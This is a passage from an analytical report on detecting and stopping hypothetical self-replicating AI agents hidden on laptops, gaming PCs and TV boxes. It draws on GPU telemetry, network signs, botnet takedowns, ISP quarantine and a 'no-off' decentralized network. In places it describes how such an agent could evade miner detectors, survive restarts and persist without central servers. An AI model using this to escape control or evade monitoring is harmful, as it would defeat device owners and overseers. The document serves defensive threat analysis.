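Tanana reports that Pott and colleagues (2023) used the main processor's counters to detect processor mining with 96% accuracy, but found that these counters were not enough to detect mining on a graphics card. When they added the card's fan speed, temperature, power, memory and load, they detected 99.86% of graphics-card miners. Tanana also describes MagTracer, which uses a magnetic sensor outside the computer. Mining can draw currents of up to 30 amperes through a card, which produce a strong magnetic field. On 14 card models, MagTracer detected more than 98% of mining with a false alarm rate under 0.7%.

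A single reading, such as GPU utilization, can be badly misleading. The L40S study reported 0% utilization for a stand-in miner that drew 87 W, twice the idle power, while Tanana's miners averaged 92% utilization. The stand-in may not behave like real mining software, but the result is a good reason to check utilization against power draw.

### What carries over from mining to inference

Detecting connections to mining pools won't reveal an agent that runs its own model, because the agent has no pool to contact. It may still exchange messages with an operator or other machines, but these don't have to follow any standard format.

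Steady load on the graphics card is also a poor sign of a hidden agent. Based on the average step in Zhu and colleagues' logs, an agent would keep the card busy only 41% of the time, leaving it idle while tools run. If the load alternated between 95% and zero, its standard deviation would be about 47 points, fifteen times the highest Tanana saw in a miner, and his detector would classify the agent as a legitimate program. A PC running several agents at once would have a steadier load, more like a miner's, because one agent can use the card while another waits for its tools.

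Memory use carries over better from detecting miners to detecting inference. An agent normally keeps its model's weights loaded between steps because reloading several gigabytes each time would be slow. But a threshold of 96% would miss an 8-billion-weight model on a 24 GB card, since the model uses only a quarter of the memory. A detector that reads processor counters could probably recognize inference too, if it were trained on a model's matrix arithmetic instead of a miner's calculations.

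Power measurements can already distinguish inference from other work, at least in data centers. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an H200 card and made five-second recordings of seventeen open-weight models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for new models. Taking 1/256 as many measurements made little difference, so a simpler sensor might be enough. However, they tested only one card, and the method requires someone to install the probe.

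*Minos* (2026) shows why power draw can help distinguish inference from other work. When an AMD data-center card ran Llama-3.1-8B, its power repeatedly spiked above the rated limit throughout the run. When the same card ran a scientific program, its power stayed near idle most of the time, with occasional bursts. An agent would interrupt the model's pattern when it paused to use tools, so a detector for agents would need examples of agents at work.

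### Telling a hidden model from the owner's own

Many people use programs such as Ollama or llama.cpp to run models on their own PCs for chat, programming or games. A hidden agent that uses the same program and weights produces the same load, so telemetry can show that a PC is running a model but not whether the owner agreed to it.

Rahman and Tajdari's work shows that ordinary readings from a graphics card can reveal what kind of work it is doing. Once a second, they recorded nine values that Nvidia cards report, including load, memory, power and temperature. They covered 1,404 runs on nine card models, including three consumer cards (a laptop's RTX 4050 and the RTX 5080 and 5090 gaming cards). Collecting the data did not measurably slow the cards. The resulting classifier distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. When they left one of the three consumer cards out of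 the training data, it still classified all the work on that card correctly.

The classifier puts inference in the same category as mining and 3D rendering, so it can't detect a hidden agent as it stands. It also relies on nobody having tampered with the readings, which is doubtful on a PC that an intruder fully controls.

| Method | What it looks for | Detection or accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
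| Tanana | Mining on a graphics card | 8 of 10 detected | 1 of 5 programs |
| Pott and colleagues, processor counters | Mining on the main processor | 96% accuracy | – |
| Pott and colleagues, with graphics readings | Mining on a graphics card | 99.86% detected | – |
| MagTracer | Mining on a graphics card | over 98% detected | under 0.7% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training a model | 98.9% detected | 3.1% |
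| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference or non-AI work | 97% accuracy | – |

False alarms matter more than the table suggests, because most PCs are clean. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 PCs run a hidden model, and a detector is as good at finding inference as MagTracer is at finding mining. It would find all or nearly all of the 10 but also raise about 70 false alarms. If 500 employees also run their own models with permission, even a detector that never mistakes other work for inference would raise 510 alarms, 500 of them for permitted use.

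Frequent checks also increase the number of false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier checks one 30-second period at a time, which makes 960 checks in eight hours. At a false-alarm rate of 3.1%, one clean PC would produce about 30 false alarms in an eight-hour day, unless the software waits for several positive results in a row before raising an alarm.

Security staff can narrow down the cause of the load by checking which program is running, who installed it, whether it is on the company's list of approved software, and whether it runs while nobody is logged in. A company that keeps such a list can also search laptops for model files that shouldn't be there. Home users rarely keep a list, but they usually know whether they have installed an AI program.

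Tanana also leaves open whether his method works while a game or an AI program is using the same card. This could be a serious limitation on gaming PCs, where both are common.

### Signs on the network

TechRadar reports that Anthropic expects two network signs of an AI worm: multi-gigabyte files arriving on newly infected devices, and traffic between machines that don't normally communicate.

A 4 GB model is about as much data as an hour and twenty minutes of high-definition video, so one download is weak evidence of hidden inference in a household that streams every evening. Uploading the model to another home is more unusual, since it fills a 20 Mbit/s uplink for 27 minutes and may disrupt the family's video calls.

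In the seven-PC example, each machine sends only about 34 KB a second while the model generates text. That is much less than a video call uses, and it adds up to 1.6 GB over the 13-hour job. The pattern is more distinctive than the volume, because two messages a second, nearly all the same size, go to the same address for hours. Long inputs are easier to spot, because each PC then uploads gigabytes.

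An internet provider can see the addresses, timing and volume of this traffic, even if encryption hides the content. Most homeowners don't notice it because they never look at their router's logs. On a company network, a laptop that exchanges data with another laptop for hours stands out, since office laptops mostly communicate with servers.

### Laptop, gaming PC and television box

No published study seems to measure how long hidden inference goes unnoticed on any of these devices. Records of other malware give a rough idea.

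| | Managed company laptop | Gaming PC | Cheap television box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who watches it | Security staff, through software on the laptop and network logs | The owner and an antivirus program | Usually nobody |
| What looks normal | Office work, so hours of inference stand out | Heavy graphics load, large downloads and loud fans | Video, on a device that shows no load figures |
| Evidence on time unnoticed | Median of 11 days for company break-ins | About three years before researchers described Crackonosh | Millions of boxes relay traffic without their owners' knowledge |

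The 11-day median comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, and covers the break-ins it investigated in 2024. These include servers as well as laptops but leave out break-ins that nobody discovered, so the true median is probably longer. Running a model for hours would be easier to notice than quietly copying documents.

Individual owners may have found and removed Crackonosh, a cryptocurrency miner distributed in pirated games, long before researchers described it. It disabled antivirus programs on the PCs it infected, so an antivirus program that has stopped working is worth checking.

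The evidence that owners don't notice hidden activity is strongest for television boxes. Centrum.cz cites reporting by Brian Krebs that millions of these boxes relay other people's traffic without their owners' knowledge. Relaying takes little computing power, though, and a box running part of a model might play video badly. Its owner would probably blame the Wi-Fi or the cheap box, especially if the malware was there from the start and the box had never worked well.

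Kumari's *TVs, appliances could become launchpads for AI-driven attacks* quotes Jaydeep Singh of the security company Kaspersky, who describes cheap connected devices as "always on, rarely monitored and seldom updated". In Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier contrasts such devices with phones and computers, which have permanent teams of engineers at Apple, Google and Microsoft to fix new flaws.

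### Large transfers against slow spread

Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly argues that the size of the models would reveal an agent. Commenting on Palisade's copying tests, he said that sending 100 GB across a company network for every new machine would be very noticeable, according to Futurism. Experts in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) also doubted that models could move around efficiently.

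100 GB is realistic for a large model, but it is seven times the size of Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits and 25 times that of an 8-billion-weight model. Smaller files hardly weaken O'Reilly's argument about company networks, where even a 4 GB transfer between two laptops would look odd to anyone monitoring them. The argument fails in homes because nobody is monitoring the network, so file size matters little there.

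SC Media reports the opposing view, that AI-driven worms could be hard to detect because they spread slowly. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026), Anthropic compares such worms to fruit flies, which multiply over days. A conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of machines within minutes, according to Tom's Hardware, and a sudden surge like that is hard for network operators to miss.

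A slower group makes fewer transfers per day, but each transfer is the same size. A group of fifteen television boxes running Gemma needs 71 to 150 hours to set up another group, so it causes one 13 GB transfer every three to six days. That averages at most 0.3 GB a day per box, which is about six minutes of high-definition video and too little for any household to notice.

The total traffic becomes easier to notice as the population grows. If a fleet the size of Kimwolf doubled at that rate, between 320,000 and 680,000 new boxes a day would each receive almost 0.9 GB, for a daily total of 280 to 590 TB. If the weights came from a public download site, its operator would see the same file going to hundreds of thousands of home IP addresses every day. If the boxes sent the weights to each other, large internet providers would see an unusual rise in uploads.

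Michael Bailey expects the model to run on only a few strong machines, which would avoid most of these transfers. But hundreds of devices contacting one gaming PC is also an unusual pattern, and it points to the machine with the model.

Kimwolf shows that a botnet can be obvious in internet-wide traffic even when the owners of the infected devices don't notice it. It briefly passed Google in a ranking of the most popular websites in 2025, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Such rankings can count how often devices look up an internet address, and nearly two million boxes were checking for instructions. An AI botnet of that size would probably attract attention in the same way, but a few hundred gaming PCs, each running a model, could go unnoticed for much longer.

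## Takedown records: who can still cut the machines off

In 2026 Dutch police seized 200 servers that controlled 17 million infected devices, according to BGR's *Huge Botnet Linked To Russia Infected Over 10 Million Devices*. Most botnets depend on servers like these, so once someone has found the servers, shutting down the botnet is almost as easy as shutting down an account at a cloud provider. An agent that carries its own weights and instructions doesn't need such servers. The parties that could still act against it are courts, domain registries, makers of operating systems and devices, security companies, internet providers and sites that host models.

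### Seizing control servers

Hijacked devices usually look up a domain name to find the control server that gives them instructions. A registry can take the name away, a hosting firm can switch off the server, and a large network operator can drop all traffic to the server's address.

The network operator Lumen began using this last method on Kimwolf in October 2025 and blocked more than 550 servers of Kimwolf and its sister botnet Aisuru in four months, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. At first the botnets' operators restored service within hours. Kimwolf grew from about 800,000 devices in mid-October to more than two million by January, so the blocking didn't stop its growth, though it may have slowed it. The founder of the security company Synthient told Krebs on Security that after one action against its control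 servers, Kimwolf went from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days.

In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany acted together against Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which had infected more than three million devices in all. US investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while Canadian and German police targeted the operators, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. The department said the operation was meant to disrupt the botnets' communications and prevent further infections, but didn't claim to have cleaned any devices.

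Police arrested an alleged Kimwolf operator in May. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reports that a new version was still running that summer, with a control system that domain registrars could not shut down. The new version had been active since February, a month before the seizures. Researchers don't know whether the same people built it.

Courts make most of these actions possible, but a court's power depends on where the people and machines are. In 2025 Google sued 25 unnamed people or entities in China over BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than 10 million devices, according to The Hacker News (2025). A New York court can't easily punish those defendants, but its orders are more useful against companies that supply domains and servers, at least in countries that will enforce them.

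A court can also let police remove malware from infected devices. In December 2023 the FBI used warrants to delete KV-botnet malware from hijacked routers in the United States. The botnet had been used for Chinese espionage. Lumen's *KV-botnet* describes a short burst of new attacks at the time, apparently the operators' attempt to save the network. American warrants don't cover routers in other countries.

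An ordinary botnet stops receiving commands when it loses its control servers. An AI agent that already has its model and a goal could continue without them. Michael Bailey expects a design in which most devices run a small program and a few powerful machines run the model. Seizures would work better against that design because the other devices would depend on those few machines.

### Botnets without central servers

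ZeroAccess, a botnet that infected about 1.9 million Windows PCs in 2013, had no central server for defenders to seize. The infected PCs passed orders and lists of peer addresses to one another. That July, the security company Symantec used a flaw in this system to detach more than 500,000 PCs from the botnet. The operators were already distributing an update that fixed the flaw, so most of the other PCs stayed in the botnet.

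In December, Microsoft and police agencies targeted the servers that ZeroAccess used for advertising fraud. When the botnet became active again in early 2015, researchers counted about 55,000 addresses, around 3% of its earlier size. The two counts used different methods, so the percentage is rough, but the botnet was clearly much smaller.

A swarm of agents would have a similar weakness. Its machines have to find each other, so an investigator who joins can learn some of their addresses. In Petals, for example, a shared directory lists which server holds which layers. Separate agents that each run a whole model don't need a directory, so they would be harder to trace from one another.

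The table compares the outcomes of the larger actions. The counts come from different methods and are approximate.

| Botnet | Devices before | Action | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess | 1.9 million | Symantec detached PCs in July 2013, and others acted against its servers in December | About 55,000 in early 2015 |
| Kimwolf | Unknown | Action against its control servers in late 2025 | Almost none, then 2 million within days |
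| Kimwolf, Aisuru and two others | Over 3 million | Seizures and police operations in three countries, March 2026 | A new version of Kimwolf active that summer, size unknown |
| NetNut | At least 2 million | Google and the FBI, July 2026 | Google estimates a loss of millions of devices |
| XCPE | 1.3 million | Google and partners, November 2026 | Control servers gone, but devices still infected |

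A botnet that goes quiet can return. Aisuru stopped its activities in September 2024 after researchers exposed it, but new variants appeared in October and November, according to APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025).

### Makers of systems and devices

An operating-system maker can disable software on people's devices. NetNut sold access to home internet connections, which it often got through code hidden in apps. Google (2026) closed the accounts NetNut used to control its network and had Play Protect, Android's built-in security software, disable the apps. But after an earlier action against a similar company, IPIDEA, Google saw operators replace lost devices by buying capacity from competitors.

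Play Protect is also missing from many of the devices that need it most. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) explains that the BadBox 2.0 devices ran an open-source version of Android without Google's protections. The XCPE boxes were certified, but their malware switched Play Protect off. The manufacturer had passed Google's tests by loading the malware only after a box first started.

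Google has since banned that manufacturer, Videostrong, and tightened its checks. This protects future buyers but doesn't clean the boxes already in homes. The malware reinstalls itself after a restart, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026). A manufacturer could normally send out an update, but Videostrong was responsible for the infection. Infobae's *Google desactivó una red de 1,3 millones de decodificadores de TV infectados* (2026) says the only remedies are to install clean software or disconnect the box.

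Retailers could also help by removing listings for unofficial boxes. Krebs on Security found third-party sellers offering them on Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart.

Gaming PCs are easier to reach because Microsoft can send a detection update to Windows PCs around the world, and independent security companies can do the same for their customers. An intruder that has disabled both kinds of update, as the Crackonosh malware did, is out of these companies' reach until the owner repairs the PC.

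Finding out how the Kimwolf botnet spread achieved more against it than blocking servers. The security company Synthient traced new infections to a weakness in IPIDEA's service and warned 11 companies offering such services on December 17, 2025. IPIDEA had apparently fixed the problem by December 25. Blocking 550 servers had taken four months, and Kimwolf could still spread through this weakness.

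### Quarantine by internet providers

An internet provider knows which customer uses an address and can cut the connection, whoever made the device. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) found that more than 87% of the addresses infected with Mirai between 2016 and 2018 belonged to broadband providers. The study also tested what a provider can do with this power, working with a European company that had several million customers.

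The company put infected customers in a "walled garden", a connection that could reach only 41 domains, including banking, webmail and security software sites. Anyone who tried to visit another site saw a page explaining the infection and how to remove it. Customers could usually release themselves by filling in a form to describe what they had done. Otherwise they could ask the company for help or wait 30 days.

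The researchers randomly assigned 123 customers to quarantine, an email or no notice. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if no infection appeared in the next 21 days either.

| Treatment | Customers | Clean within 14 days | Median infection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

The difference between quarantine and no notice is 18 percentage points, but with so few customers the true difference could be from about 3 to 33 points. Email had no measurable effect.

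The high success rate without any notice is probably due to restarts, which remove Mirai. In the provider's business network, where customers restart devices less often, only 58% were clean after 14 days and the median infection lasted 198 hours. Malware that survives a restart, such as XCPE, would probably last longer in homes too. An agent that keeps its weights on disk and launches when the device starts would also survive a restart.

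In an earlier group of 97 quarantined customers, only 5% had another infection in the next five months, although vulnerable devices in the laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation for the low rate. Many customers hadn't understood the problem, and some ran antivirus software on a PC to clean a different device.

Quarantine hinders an agent even before anyone cleans the device. If the machine can reach only 41 domains, the agent can't work in a swarm or copy itself to another home, though it may still reach other devices in the same house.

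A provider has to know about an infection before it can quarantine the device. This one relied on a daily list from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines, and on a typical day the list contained only about a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see. Mirai is also easier to detect because it constantly scans for new victims, which a slower agent might not do. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* sums up the method as "Quarantining works but is costly". Providers have little incentive to look harder for infections, since quarantine generates support calls and mostly protects other people.

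### When a population shrinks

According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Anthropic cites the quarantine results as a possible defense against self-replicating AI, but also says we should prepare for a world where such replicators are here to stay. Whether they stay depends on R, the number of new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. R is a copy's average lifetime divided by the time it needs to make another. If R stays below 1, the population shrinks and eventually dies out, even if nobody finds all the copies or a central server.

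Suppose a copy takes 100 hours to make, within the 28 to 150 hours Zhou and Freeman estimated for television boxes. If every infection ends within 14 days, interpolating between Çetin and colleagues' figures gives an average infection time of roughly 130 hours without notice and 70 hours with quarantine. R, the average number of new copies each copy makes before it is removed, is then 1.3 without notice and 0.7 with quarantine. If the risk of removal is constant, the population would double about every 12 days without notice. With quarantine it would halve about every week, falling from a thousand copies to one in about ten weeks.

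| Time to make a copy | R without notice | R with quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| 100 hours | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 150 hours | 0.9 | 0.5 |

So quarantine could stop only a slow replicator, and only if it reached enough households. At 100 hours per copy, providers would have to quarantine more than half of the infected customers to bring R below 1. If they found only a tenth, R would be about 1.24, barely lower than with no quarantine.

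The 14-day limit makes the example optimistic. Three of the 40 quarantined customers were still infected at that point. If they stayed infected for another 50 days, the average infection would last 160 hours and R would rise to 1.6. A few neglected devices can therefore keep a population growing even when most owners act quickly.

Averages can also mislead when the devices differ. Suppose a copy on a television box makes an average of 0.5 copies on other boxes and 0.2 on PCs, while a copy on a PC makes 0.5 on other PCs and 2 on boxes. Neither population could survive alone, but together they grow by about 13% per generation, because copies on PCs spread to boxes and copies on boxes occasionally spread back to PCs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar example with invented numbers. In that example, isolating the systems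 and preventing infections from persisting reduces the combined growth factor from 1.092 to 0.381.

No single action can switch off a population without a center, but enough separate actions can make it die out. Anyone with a saved copy can start it again, so defenders would have to keep R below 1 permanently.

### Slower copying and fewer open devices

Sites that host models could try to slow copying by removing a model, requiring users to log in, or blocking addresses that download it in suspicious ways. An agent that fetches its weights from a public site could then get them from an infected device instead, but more slowly. Gemma's 13 GB takes 17 minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s and 87 minutes to upload from a home connection at 20 Mbit/s. Even if a copy otherwise takes only 28 hours to make, the extra 70 minutes reduces R by about 4%. The greater benefit may be that internet providers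 could notice the uploads more easily.

Removing a popular open model from one site leaves in place the copies people have already downloaded, so a host has much more influence in the first hours after a release than a year later.

Securing devices lowers R more reliably, because a copy then finds fewer places to go. If R would otherwise be 1.3, securing 23% of the vulnerable devices is enough to bring it down to 1. If R would be 4.6, it takes 78%. The general formula is

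share to secure = 1 − 1 ÷ R

Since 2020, California has required new connected devices to have a unique password or to make the owner set one. Britain has banned universal default passwords on new consumer devices since April 2024. These rules address the weakness that Mirai mainly exploited, but they don't require anyone to replace older devices, and authorities can't easily enforce them against small foreign sellers.

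They would also have done little against Kimwolf. Many of the boxes it infected had an interface that required no password, and others came with malware already installed. Requiring manufacturers to close such interfaces and provide security updates would help more, as would making online shops responsible for what they sell.

### Lawful networks with no off switch

Some developers want to build networks that run with the consent of everyone involved and that nobody can switch off alone. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes training and running large models on computers whose owners receive a share of the model in return. Each participant would hold only part of the weights, and nobody could extract the whole model.

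Long calls the difficulty of stopping such a model the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main risk of his proposal. The model keeps running as long as enough participants remain online to hold it. Participants lose income if they leave, and newcomers can earn money by replacing them. Long cites Bitcoin as evidence of how much computing power payments can attract. In 2022 its miners used an average of about 17 gigawatts, roughly 70 times what 350,000 H100 chips draw at full power.

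He suggests one way to stop a training run in an emergency. If the network checks only occasional samples of the work, outsiders could join and ruin the run with bad results, accepting the financial penalties. Better checking would make the network more reliable but would also block this kind of sabotage. Shi and colleagues sabotaged shared inference, which suggests that something similar might work on a finished model, at least until somebody develops better checks.

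Long says all participants would have to withdraw within a short time, but a network that kept its weights unextractable would fail well before that. Suppose 1,000 participants hold a model in 100 parts, with ten copies of each part. If a random half of them left at once, there would be a 91% chance that every part still had at least one holder. If three-quarters left, the chance would be 0.3%, and any missing parts would be lost unless somebody had a backup. A slow departure would be less effective, because the remaining participants could copy the parts to new machines. An open-weight model doesn't have this weakness, since anyone can download it and start again.

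Long argues that decentralized networks would still reduce the overall risk from advanced AI because their training data and methods would be public, many participants would have to agree to changes, and no single company would control the model. He works at Pluralis Research, which develops this kind of network, so he has an interest in the conclusion. His point about income also weakens the argument, because the people who would have to vote to stop a dangerous model would be earning money from it.

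A lawful network is easier to stop than a botnet in some respects. Its participants may have registered businesses, bank accounts and large electricity bills, and courts can order them to disconnect where the law allows it. However, participants in other countries could keep the model running if they held all its parts.
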